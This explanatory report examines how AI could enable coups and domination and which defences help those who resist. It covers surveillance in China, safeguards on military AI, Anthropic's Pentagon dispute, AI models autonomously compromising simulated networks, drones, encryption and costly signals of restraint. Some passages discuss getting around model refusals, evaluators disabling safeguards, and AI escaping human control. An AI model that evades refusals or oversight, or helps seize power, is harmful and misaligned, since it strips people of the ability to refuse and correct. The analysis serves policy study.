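The best evidence on how AI already affects resistance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. They identified the purchases that police and other security agencies made from facial-recognition companies.

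They found that local governments buy this technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Finding out whether the technology works was harder. The police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places would mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore used 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, to predict where unrest would break out when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Because the police can't control the weather, the researchers could test whether the same weather conditions favourable to unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

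When the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. When the police had also bought more cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use of AI, and not just efficient local government, was responsible for the reduction.

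The result concerns only the part of unrest that varies with the weather, so it does not mean that AI prevented a quarter of all protests. It is also statistically fairly weak for AI without cameras, passing only the looser 10% test in two of the four versions. In the estimates for AI and cameras together, places with more of both had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because governments buy the equipment where discontent is growing.

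Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of the change that Forethought fears, but the change is still limited. The software could pick out a face in a crowd, but officers still had to study the results and make the arrest.

Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. Their study also can't show whether soldiers would obey orders in a national crisis, or what far more capable systems might do. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite widespread camera surveillance, and the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. The police later traced and detained some protesters, and the Communist Party's hold on power was never in serious doubt.

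### Safeguards when the government can change the rules

Forethought proposes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. The hardest test for each is a government that can rewrite laws, dismiss officials and declare an emergency.

Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. This would help against a general who tried to seize parliament, but less against a ruler who had first changed the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, even ones that broke the constitution. An AI trained to refuse only unlawful orders might have obeyed his government from then on.

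A ban on particular acts would be harder to get around. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Any domestic uprising would then be left to the human army, so soldiers could still refuse orders where refusal matters most. But anyone who can retrain the weapons can remove the ban, so several independent people would have to approve any retraining.

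Audits could find hidden loyalties if inspectors could examine the model's workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone could check for later changes. A president could dismiss the inspectors or classify their work. He might not need to, because an audit cannot stop a ruler who openly demands loyal machines. Audits are mainly useful as an early warning, while officers and legislators can still act.

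Giving legislatures and courts their own access to advanced AI would help them spot suspicious military purchases and clever legal manoeuvres. However, a government could cut off that access in the name of national security. A US government order in June 2026 against foreign use of Anthropic's models ended up cutting off every customer. A parliament that ran its own models on its own computers would be safer, but it would still have no troops. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI officials loyal to the president might not do so.

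Divided control of military AI seems the most promising of these ideas. Many officers could each command a few machines, or large operations could require the approval of several people. Anyone planning a coup would still face the problem Singh describes of persuading officers who are watching one another. Suppose a ruler needs ten officers to approve an attack on parliament, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only about 3%. But if the ruler first replaces seven of them with loyalists who are certain to agree, the chance rises to about 34%. Divided control therefore works only if the ruler can't choose all the officers, and it is easier to replace ten officers than the thousands of soldiers whose cooperation a ruler needs in a traditional army.

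Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they would still help. Many leaders may try to seize power only if they get an easy opportunity. Removing a safeguard also takes power away from other people, which warns them and may lead them to resist. The argument is convincing for a country where courts, parties and generals still have some independence.

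This argument is much less convincing for a country that is already a dictatorship, and Forethought says its safeguards are meant for democracies. The best hope in a dictatorship may be the ruler's own fear of a coup. If a single system commanded the whole army, anyone who seized that system would control the army. Dictators have often split their forces for this reason, as Saddam Hussein did with his Republican Guard. A ruler might therefore divide control of his machines, or keep some human soldiers to guard against them, and those people could still refuse orders.

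### When a company refuses

While governments still buy their AI from private companies, a company can also refuse, as Anthropic did in a 2026 dispute with the US defence department. The department wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. In early March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars the government and its contractors from using a company's products on government projects.

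Courts have disagreed about the case. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to block the designation while it considered the company's challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in late August Lin found the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government was expected to appeal, and an official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* said the designation still stood.

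The dispute shows what happens when a supplier refuses a government, though nothing in it suggests that the department was planning to seize power. A company's refusal can cover every copy of its model at once, which no single soldier's refusal could do, but it also gives the government a single target to punish. Anthropic could fight back because it had money, lawyers and an independent judge, whereas a company in a dictatorship would probably have only the money.

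The government can also go to another supplier. Lin remarked that the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it had three alternatives. Unless all the leading companies set the same limits, one company's refusal mostly delays the government and may leave it with a somewhat worse system.

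The department's objection deserves some weight too. Few people would want a company's chief executive to decide how an elected government may defend the country, and Forethought itself counts such executives among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that Congress should write limits on surveillance into law rather than leave them to companies. A democratic government can change suppliers quietly, but it has to win a public vote to change a law.

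### How much of the work AI can do now

Of the people a ruler relies on, AI is closest to replacing those who carry out surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Many of them opened letters, listened to calls and wrote reports. Current AI can transcribe, translate and summarise letters and calls very cheaply, so a modern regime could watch far more people with a much smaller staff. That would leave fewer officials who might lose faith in the regime or warn a dissident.

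Replacing officials who make decisions is harder, because people still have to set AI agents' goals and correct their mistakes. A ministry could probably operate with fewer junior staff, but a ruler who handed whole departments to today's systems would take a large risk.

Soldiers and riot police are further from being replaced. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones but have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold ground. Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

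All three of Forethought's routes require AI much more capable than anything available when it published the report in April 2025. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. AI has improved quickly since then, but mostly at work done on a computer. For now, AI can make repression cheaper, but a ruler still needs many people to carry it out.

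That protection could fail well before machines can do every job. A ruler might need only enough obedient machines to win the first few days of a crisis, because wavering officers would then join the side that seemed to be winning. A worrying sign would be a government giving armed robots to the forces guarding its capital and letting the leader command them without going through officers who could refuse.

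## Whether present defensive tools favour those who resist

As long as rulers need people to carry out their orders, those who might resist have time to equip themselves. But a tool that protects a foreign government may do nothing for a citizen, and many tools also help the ruler. The evidence is most complete for computer security, where AI has recently become much better at both attack and defence.

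### What AI can do to a network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI also used to compare open and closed models. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and had nobody defending them.

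AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its network had encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for intruders, and AISI had not planted a way in. The models had to take control of the research department's Windows computers without being given a login. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

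Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. These samples are small, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. But the improvement over a model that never succeeded is too large to be luck.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a government could attack 10,000 networks for about $1.7 million. If only 5% of the attacks worked, it would break into 500 networks for roughly $3,400 each. Most of the defenders would pay far more than that for a single security specialist.

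Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-guarded network in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and a setup error let the models start further inside than intended. No human team was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The simulated network may also have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

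The security company Irregular found a similar limit in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%, and it never defeated a fully hardened target. A defender with a good team watching the network may therefore still have an advantage, but many hospitals, town councils and small governments have no such team.

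For now, these abilities probably help attackers more than defenders, and the states with the best models benefit most. Weaker states will get them later. Haigh expects open models to have comparable skills during 2027, given how far they usually lag behind the best models. A weaker state could then use these open models to sabotage a stronger one, but repressive governments could also use them against exiles and opposition parties.

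### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Defenders can use the same skills to find their own weaknesses first. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their research platform for weaknesses, and fixed several real problems. Anthropic tried this on a much larger scale with Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything as good.

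Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released just over 9,300 repairs, which is about 7% of the total. These figures come from a survey of 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

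Progress looks slower still in Anthropic's public record of its own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 repairs among 37,966 findings on 2 November, or about 0.6%. That figure is somewhat unfair to developers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. They had repaired about 4% of the roughly 5,100 distinct, confirmed flaws it had reported. The record may also miss some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the record and only 15 repairs.

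Human review has become the bottleneck in dealing with security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to developers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and only six were confirmed, all of low severity.

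Large companies are coping better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But those companies, and most governments, also rely on free, open-source software that a few volunteers maintain. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, which may help pay for fixing that software.

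A software patch protects only the computers on which it is installed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch for a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had known about and kept secret. Two months later the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

Releasing a software patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose half of the users who haven't yet installed a patch do so each month. If attackers need a month to work out the flaw, half of all users are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that month to a day, about 98% are still exposed. Defenders would have to install patches about 30 times as fast to bring that share back down to half.

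The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours. Many can't, because they have to test each update first or can't turn off the machine that needs it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that distribution, cost and a lack of staff can delay repairs that already exist. A rich state can hire people to solve these problems, while a poor one may stay exposed to publicly known flaws for months.

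Citizens benefit from this work because modern phones install updates automatically. Each repair to Apple's or Google's software closes a hole the police might have used to read a dissident's messages, and the dissident doesn't need to understand the flaw or pay for the repair. A ruler can still buy knowledge of new flaws, but the price rises as flaws become rarer.

### Who gets the best models first

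Selective access gives defenders a head start without giving the same tool to every attacker. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing in June 2026, according to the security news site CyberScoop. In October it reorganised access into three levels. Security teams and software maintainers can apply to one level for defensive uses, and organisations can apply to another to carry out simulated attacks as well. The third level has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids, air traffic and transfers between banks. Existing members would move to this third level, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

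OpenAI similarly releases Astra to the public with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

These programmes are useful against criminals and states hostile to the United States, but they are a poor defence against the United States itself. Anthropic and the American government jointly vet the members of Anthropic's least restricted level, so the government has a say in who can use the best model to test, for example, the French power grid. It can also cut off foreign users, as it briefly did in June 2026. If China took the lead, customers of Chinese firms could be in the same position.

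Foreign defenders who lost access to American models could fall back on an open model from a few months earlier. That would be a modest loss in peacetime, but if breaking into a network costs a few hundred dollars, a leading state could do a great deal of damage in four months. Governments that worry about this should probably use the American models to repair as much as they can while they have them, and keep a good open model on their own computers. Much of the NCSC's advice needs no AI, and Haigh said none of it was new. It includes disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, keeping tested backups and replacing passwords with safer logins.

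The access programmes do even less for people resisting their own government. Applicants have to prove who they are, which an underground newspaper can't safely do. Its best hope is that someone else uses the model to repair the software it relies on.

### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Ukraine provides the best evidence that cheap weapons can help a smaller force. It had almost no navy after the Russian invasion of 2022, yet its missiles and explosive boats sank enough ships to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers, while American officials put the number at about 20. The drones cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each and destroyed aircraft worth many millions.

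Russia has cheap drones as well. On the night of 7 September 2025 it launched 810 drones and decoys, and Ukraine said it had shot down or jammed 747 of them (92%). In the first days of the 2026 war, the United Arab Emirates claimed to have stopped more than 90% of over 500 Iranian drones. Both figures come from governments at war, which have reason to exaggerate their success, and the Ukrainian total includes decoys that carried no explosives. Even if the rates are accurate, dozens of drones got through, and a few disabled Amazon's data centres in the Emirates.

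What it costs to stop a drone depends on the interceptor:

cost per drone stopped = price of an interceptor / chance that it hits

One of Russia's long-range attack drones costs perhaps $35,000, though estimates vary widely, and a Patriot missile costs about $4 million. If the missile hits 90% of the time, stopping one drone costs $4.4 million on average, or about 127 times the drone's price. Ukraine has therefore developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping one drone costs $6,000 on average, about a sixth of the attack drone's price. These hit rates are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the cost of radars and crews. It also leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed, and firing even a Patriot is well worth the cost if it saves a power station.

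In the Gulf, Iran was much weaker than the United States and Israel, but it used drones and missiles to damage rich neighbours and deter most oil tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. This gave its enemies a reason to stop, but it didn't protect Iran from their bombers. Cheap drones seem to be much better at making a war expensive for a stronger state than at stopping its aircraft.

A smaller force also needs a reliable supply of drones. Ukraine assembles millions a year, but it has relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and China has tightened its export rules. A country facing domination by China would need another source of these parts before the crisis began.

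Myanmar is a better guide to what drones can do for citizens. After the army took power in 2021, rebels adapted farming and hobby drones to drop small bombs. In late 2023, an alliance of ethnic armies used such drones in an offensive that captured many military posts. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, mostly Chinese, and recovered some of the lost towns in 2025. The rebels had recognised what drones could do sooner, but the government could buy more of them once it caught up. The rebels also held territory where they could build workshops and train, which would be much harder for a protest movement in a closely watched city.

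### If the stronger side can build far more

Many of today's drones still need a trained pilot, which limits how many an army can use at once. If they could find and attack targets by themselves, the limit would be how many a country could build. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of what such numbers are worth. Suppose two forces of A and B weapons fight, every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, and a and b measure how effective each side's weapons are. The following quantity then stays constant throughout the battle:

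aA² − bB²

Because the numbers are squared, a large force does much better than its size suggests. If 3,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force destroys all 1,000 and has about 2,828 left, since 3,000² − 1,000² is roughly 2,828². It loses only about 172. The smaller force could fight to a draw only if each of its drones were nine times as effective.

The smaller side usually does better in real battles than in this example. It can hide, fight from prepared positions or attack a small part of the enemy at a time, and one drone can't see the whole battlefield. If weapons could only fight one against one, the larger force would lose 1,000 drones instead of 172, but it would still have 2,000 left.

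Ukraine's experience is encouraging for weaker states only while the stronger side can't build far more weapons than they can. If AI and robots let one country produce a hundred times as many autonomous weapons as its neighbours, cheap drones would help that country most. Citizens resisting their own ruler would be even worse off than those neighbours, because they have no factories and the ruler would no longer need to recruit drone pilots.

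### Messages and shutdowns

Encryption comes closest to favouring the weak no matter how rich their opponent is. Messaging apps such as Signal scramble a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Even a fairly short modern key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A government with a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and with a thousand times as many computers it would still need ten billion years.

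Governments therefore look for ways around the encryption. They hack the phone, force its owner to unlock it or put an informer in the group chat. They can also learn a lot from who contacts whom and when. AI makes these methods more productive, since it can read everything on a seized phone in minutes. It might also find a weakness in the mathematics behind some kinds of encryption, and everyone who relies on them could then lose their protection at once.

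A ruler can also shut the network down. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access. NetBlocks, a group that monitors shutdowns, measured traffic at around 1% of its usual level. Many Iranians get around censorship with virtual private networks, which pass traffic through servers abroad, but these need a working connection. Security forces killed thousands of people while most of the country was offline.

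Some people still had Starlink terminals, which smugglers had been bringing into Iran for years. A common estimate was about 50,000 terminals in a country of roughly 90 million people. If 20 people shared each one, only about 1% of the population could have got online. But the terminals were enough to get evidence out, including videos of rows of bodies at a mortuary near Tehran. The government jammed the signals, with uneven success, and searched homes for dishes.

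The terminals made the killings harder to hide but did not prevent them, and the regime survived the protests. It also helped Iranians that their government was an enemy of the United States, where Starlink is based. Starlink waived its fees for them. People resisting the American government, or one it wanted to protect, could hardly count on the same help. Ukraine could not always count on Starlink either, since Musk refused its request over Crimea.

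Shutdowns hurt the ruler too, because businesses, banks and officials need the internet. Iran has reduced this damage by building a domestic network that can keep some services running and by giving trusted users access to the outside world. The better these measures work, the longer a regime can keep everyone else disconnected.

Apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth need no company or satellite, but each hop covers only tens of metres, so they work best in a dense crowd. They can also be less secure than their users believe. Protesters in Hong Kong used one called Bridgefy in 2019, and security researchers showed the following year that an eavesdropper could track its users and read their messages.

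### Making surveillance less useful

Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an Oxford paper, argue that machine-learning researchers pay too little attention to tools that could help the public resist. They identify four gaps:

- Evidence: few people have measured how widely anyone uses the existing safeguards.
- Capability: some technical problems remain unsolved, such as how to protect privacy in very large models without making them much less useful.
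- Deployment: governments almost never switch safeguards on by default in their own AI systems.
- Asymmetry: authoritarian governments already have more power, so even small improvements in defence matter.

They want the field to focus on privacy, mathematically rigorous ways to explain a model's decisions, and tools that let users interfere with surveillance.

Differential privacy, one of the methods they want researchers to work on, limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from a set of data. Suppose a survey asks people whether they attended a protest. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A protester says "yes" three quarters of the time and anyone else one quarter of the time. If 1% of people attended, someone who said "yes" has only about a 3% chance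 of having been there. The researchers can still estimate total attendance, because the random answers average out over a large group.

This works very well if whoever designs the survey wants to protect people, but a secret police force would leave out the coin. The benefit of explaining a model's decisions also depends on who uses the explanation. A court could use it to overturn an unfair arrest, while a dictator's police might use it to improve their system. Both safeguards are most valuable in countries that still have independent courts and regulators, where they could limit what a future ruler inherits.

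Only the proposal for user tools gives citizens something they could use without the government's consent. Such tools are difficult to make, as facial recognition shows. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that makes tiny changes to people's photographs so that facial-recognition systems learn the wrong face. The following year, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that newer systems could defeat it, even for photographs people had already posted. Police can wait years for software that overcomes the changes a citizen made before posting a photograph.

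Barez and his co-authors are probably right that small improvements matter. A tool that hides one organiser for an extra month might let a movement grow large enough to survive an arrest. But among the user tools tried so far, encrypted messaging has a much better record than attempts to fool cameras.

### Disease and false information

Air filters and good masks protect against a germ no matter who released it, and they give the owner no power over others. But they do little for citizens resisting their own ruler, because a ruler would rarely want to start an epidemic at home. Disease tracking is more dangerous because a health system can easily become a tool of repression. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the COVID health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which stopped many of them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The authorities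 later punished five officials.

Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, lists social manipulation among the technologies that could help a totalitarian ruler. Community Notes can help counter it where people are free to write and read the corrections, and would make a foreign propaganda campaign somewhat less effective. However, a correction often appears after most readers have moved on, and a ruler who controlled the platform could delete the notes or decide who was allowed to write them.

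The table gives rough judgements for the main tools as they stand in late 2026.

| Tool | Who gains most | Strength of the evidence | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that finds software flaws | Attackers with the best models, then rich defenders | Good on simulated networks, weak on guarded real ones | Most users installing repairs within hours |
| Early access to the best models | Large firms and states on good terms with Washington | Good on who has access, weak on attacks prevented | An American decision to cut off foreigners |
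| Cheap attack drones | Weaker states, and rebels for a time | Strong from Ukraine, mixed from Myanmar | Mass production of autonomous weapons by the stronger side |
| Interceptor drones | States facing many cheap drones | Fair, but mostly from governments at war | Faster drones or much larger attacks |
| Encrypted messaging | Citizens | Very strong for the encryption, weaker for the phones | Cheap phone hacking or an enforceable ban |
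| Satellite terminals | Citizens whose ruler is an American opponent | Fair, mainly from Iran | Better jamming or a refusal by the owner |
| Tools that fool facial recognition | The ruler, who can upgrade later | Fair | A disguise that also works on future systems |
| Air filters and masks | Everyone, including the ruler | Good for ordinary disease, untested against a state | A weapon that doesn't spread through the air |
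| Public corrections of false posts | Citizens of free countries | Weak against a determined state | Government control of the platform |

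## Whether a leading state could bind itself not to dominate

Weaker states would need less protection if the leading state could make itself unable, or at least very unwilling, to dominate them. The leader might want this too, because a rival that expects to lose its independence may launch a preventive attack. The AI policy researchers Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reduce that danger through restraint, which means convincing other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had AI powerful enough to do so. They argue only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a war, not that it is the best one. The United States set a partial precedent during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a war.

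### Promises that cost something

An aggressive government can make the same promises as a peaceful one, so a rival learns very little from promises alone. Scholars of international relations study costly signals, which either reveal a government's intentions or change what it would gain by breaking its word. These signals come in four kinds, and most of the standard examples come from states trying to show they are willing to fight.

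| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by acting as it said it would | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if the state does go to war |

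Sunk and instalment costs are poor proof of restraint. A government that secretly plans to dominate others has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked preventively, so it would pay at least as much to look peaceful. Once it had its lead, these costs would give it no reason to hold back, because it would have paid or would owe the same amount whatever it did next.

Tying hands can work in principle, because in Patell and Guest's model an aggressive state keeps a promise not to dominate if the penalty for breaking it at least equals the gain from domination. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country profited. Foreign governments normally punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it again, but this would hardly matter to a state that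 ruled them. A promise may therefore stop binding a state once it no longer needs allies or trading partners, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

Intentions can also change, a difficulty called the type shift problem. A president may sincerely intend not to dominate other countries but leave office two years before the state gains a decisive lead. If each new president had a 10% chance of being willing to dominate, the chance that at least one of the next five would be willing is about 41%. Having such power might also change someone who had never wanted it.

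Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could adopt fairly soon. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, tell more members of Congress about secret AI-designed weapons, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The consultation law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. No single measure would reassure a frightened rival, but Patell and Guest think that several together might.

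### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes it very hard or impossible for a state to dominate others, even if it later wants to. It would solve both problems because it would hold no matter how much the state had to gain or who was in office.

One approach is for developers to remove abilities such as designing new weapons from their models, or to train the models to refuse such requests even from their own government. They could also write respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. But users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training behind them. A model that did only ordinary science might still make a discovery with military uses, so a strict guarantee could rule out a lot of useful research. The guarantee would also have to carry over to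 each new generation of AI, so a model that helped build its successor would have to make sure that the successor refused too.

That last requirement is itself dangerous. Engineers want to be able to correct an AI's goals when they discover a mistake, and this requirement would have them deliberately give up that ability. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could lock in malicious principles just as well. A dictator who wanted an AI to pursue his goals after his death would need this technique, so research meant to stop a state from dominating others might make it easier for a ruler to entrench his power at home.

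### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative mechanisms. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. A fixed sum would also matter less as the economy grew. A trillion dollars is about 3% of a year's American output now, but would be only 0.3% if the economy grew tenfold. AI chips look more promising. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. The host would need a reliable way to detect an American attack and destroy the chips before American forces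 could seize them. The United States would need to be sure that the host couldn't read or alter its work. Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical artefacts, since AI can't make more of those.

In 1987, Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons that work only in defence. A shield would fire only after its sensors detected an attack, so its owner could not use it to strike first. It would need software that neither side could fool, because the owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Rivals would also want proof that nobody had removed the locks and that the owner had few ordinary weapons left.

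A location lock would be simpler, because a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. But such a missile would be useless for retaliation, so a nuclear power would have to keep other missiles without the lock, and its rivals would worry about those.

Automatic degradation would punish a state by disabling its own assets. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The sensors would have to be extremely hard to trick, since an enemy that could forge the signal could cripple the country. The switch would also have to cover any data centres and models the government built later.

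The closest precedent is the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A penalty that is legally automatic may still depend on governments to enforce it. A physical switch would avoid this weakness, but nobody could stop it if it went off by mistake.

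### How certain the rival is

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very difficult to make a credible promise not to dominate if its rivals are confident that it will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. Making such a promise becomes easier if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get it or abuse it.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 units of value if it were dominated, and 20 if it fought a preventive war that was certain to succeed. It gains from attacking only if it thinks the chance of being dominated otherwise is above 20%.

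| Rival's estimate that America will gain a decisive lead | Chance of American aggression, given that lead, that the rival would tolerate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 64% | 31% |
| 25% | 80% |

A rival in the last row might need very little reassurance. The promise would also only have to last until the rival caught up. If China expected to do so within ten years, it would have to trust the United States only for that long.

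This is better news for avoiding war than for avoiding domination. Promises are more believable when the lead is doubtful than when it is real and large, which is when weaker states most need them. A government that planned to dominate others could also use modest signs of restraint to keep them calm until they could no longer resist. Weaker states should therefore give much more weight to steps that reduce what the leader can do than to evidence of its good character.

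### The case against racing

A state could also avoid frightening its rivals by not racing for a decisive lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may lose, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They consider the last danger the worst, because an AI that escaped human control could dominate the winner along with everyone else.

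Racing makes this more likely partly because it leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Competing countries also keep more secrets from one another, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for all of them.

The usual objection to holding back is that the other country will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* uses made-up payoffs to illustrate this problem. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. With these payoffs, racing looks better for each country whatever the other does.

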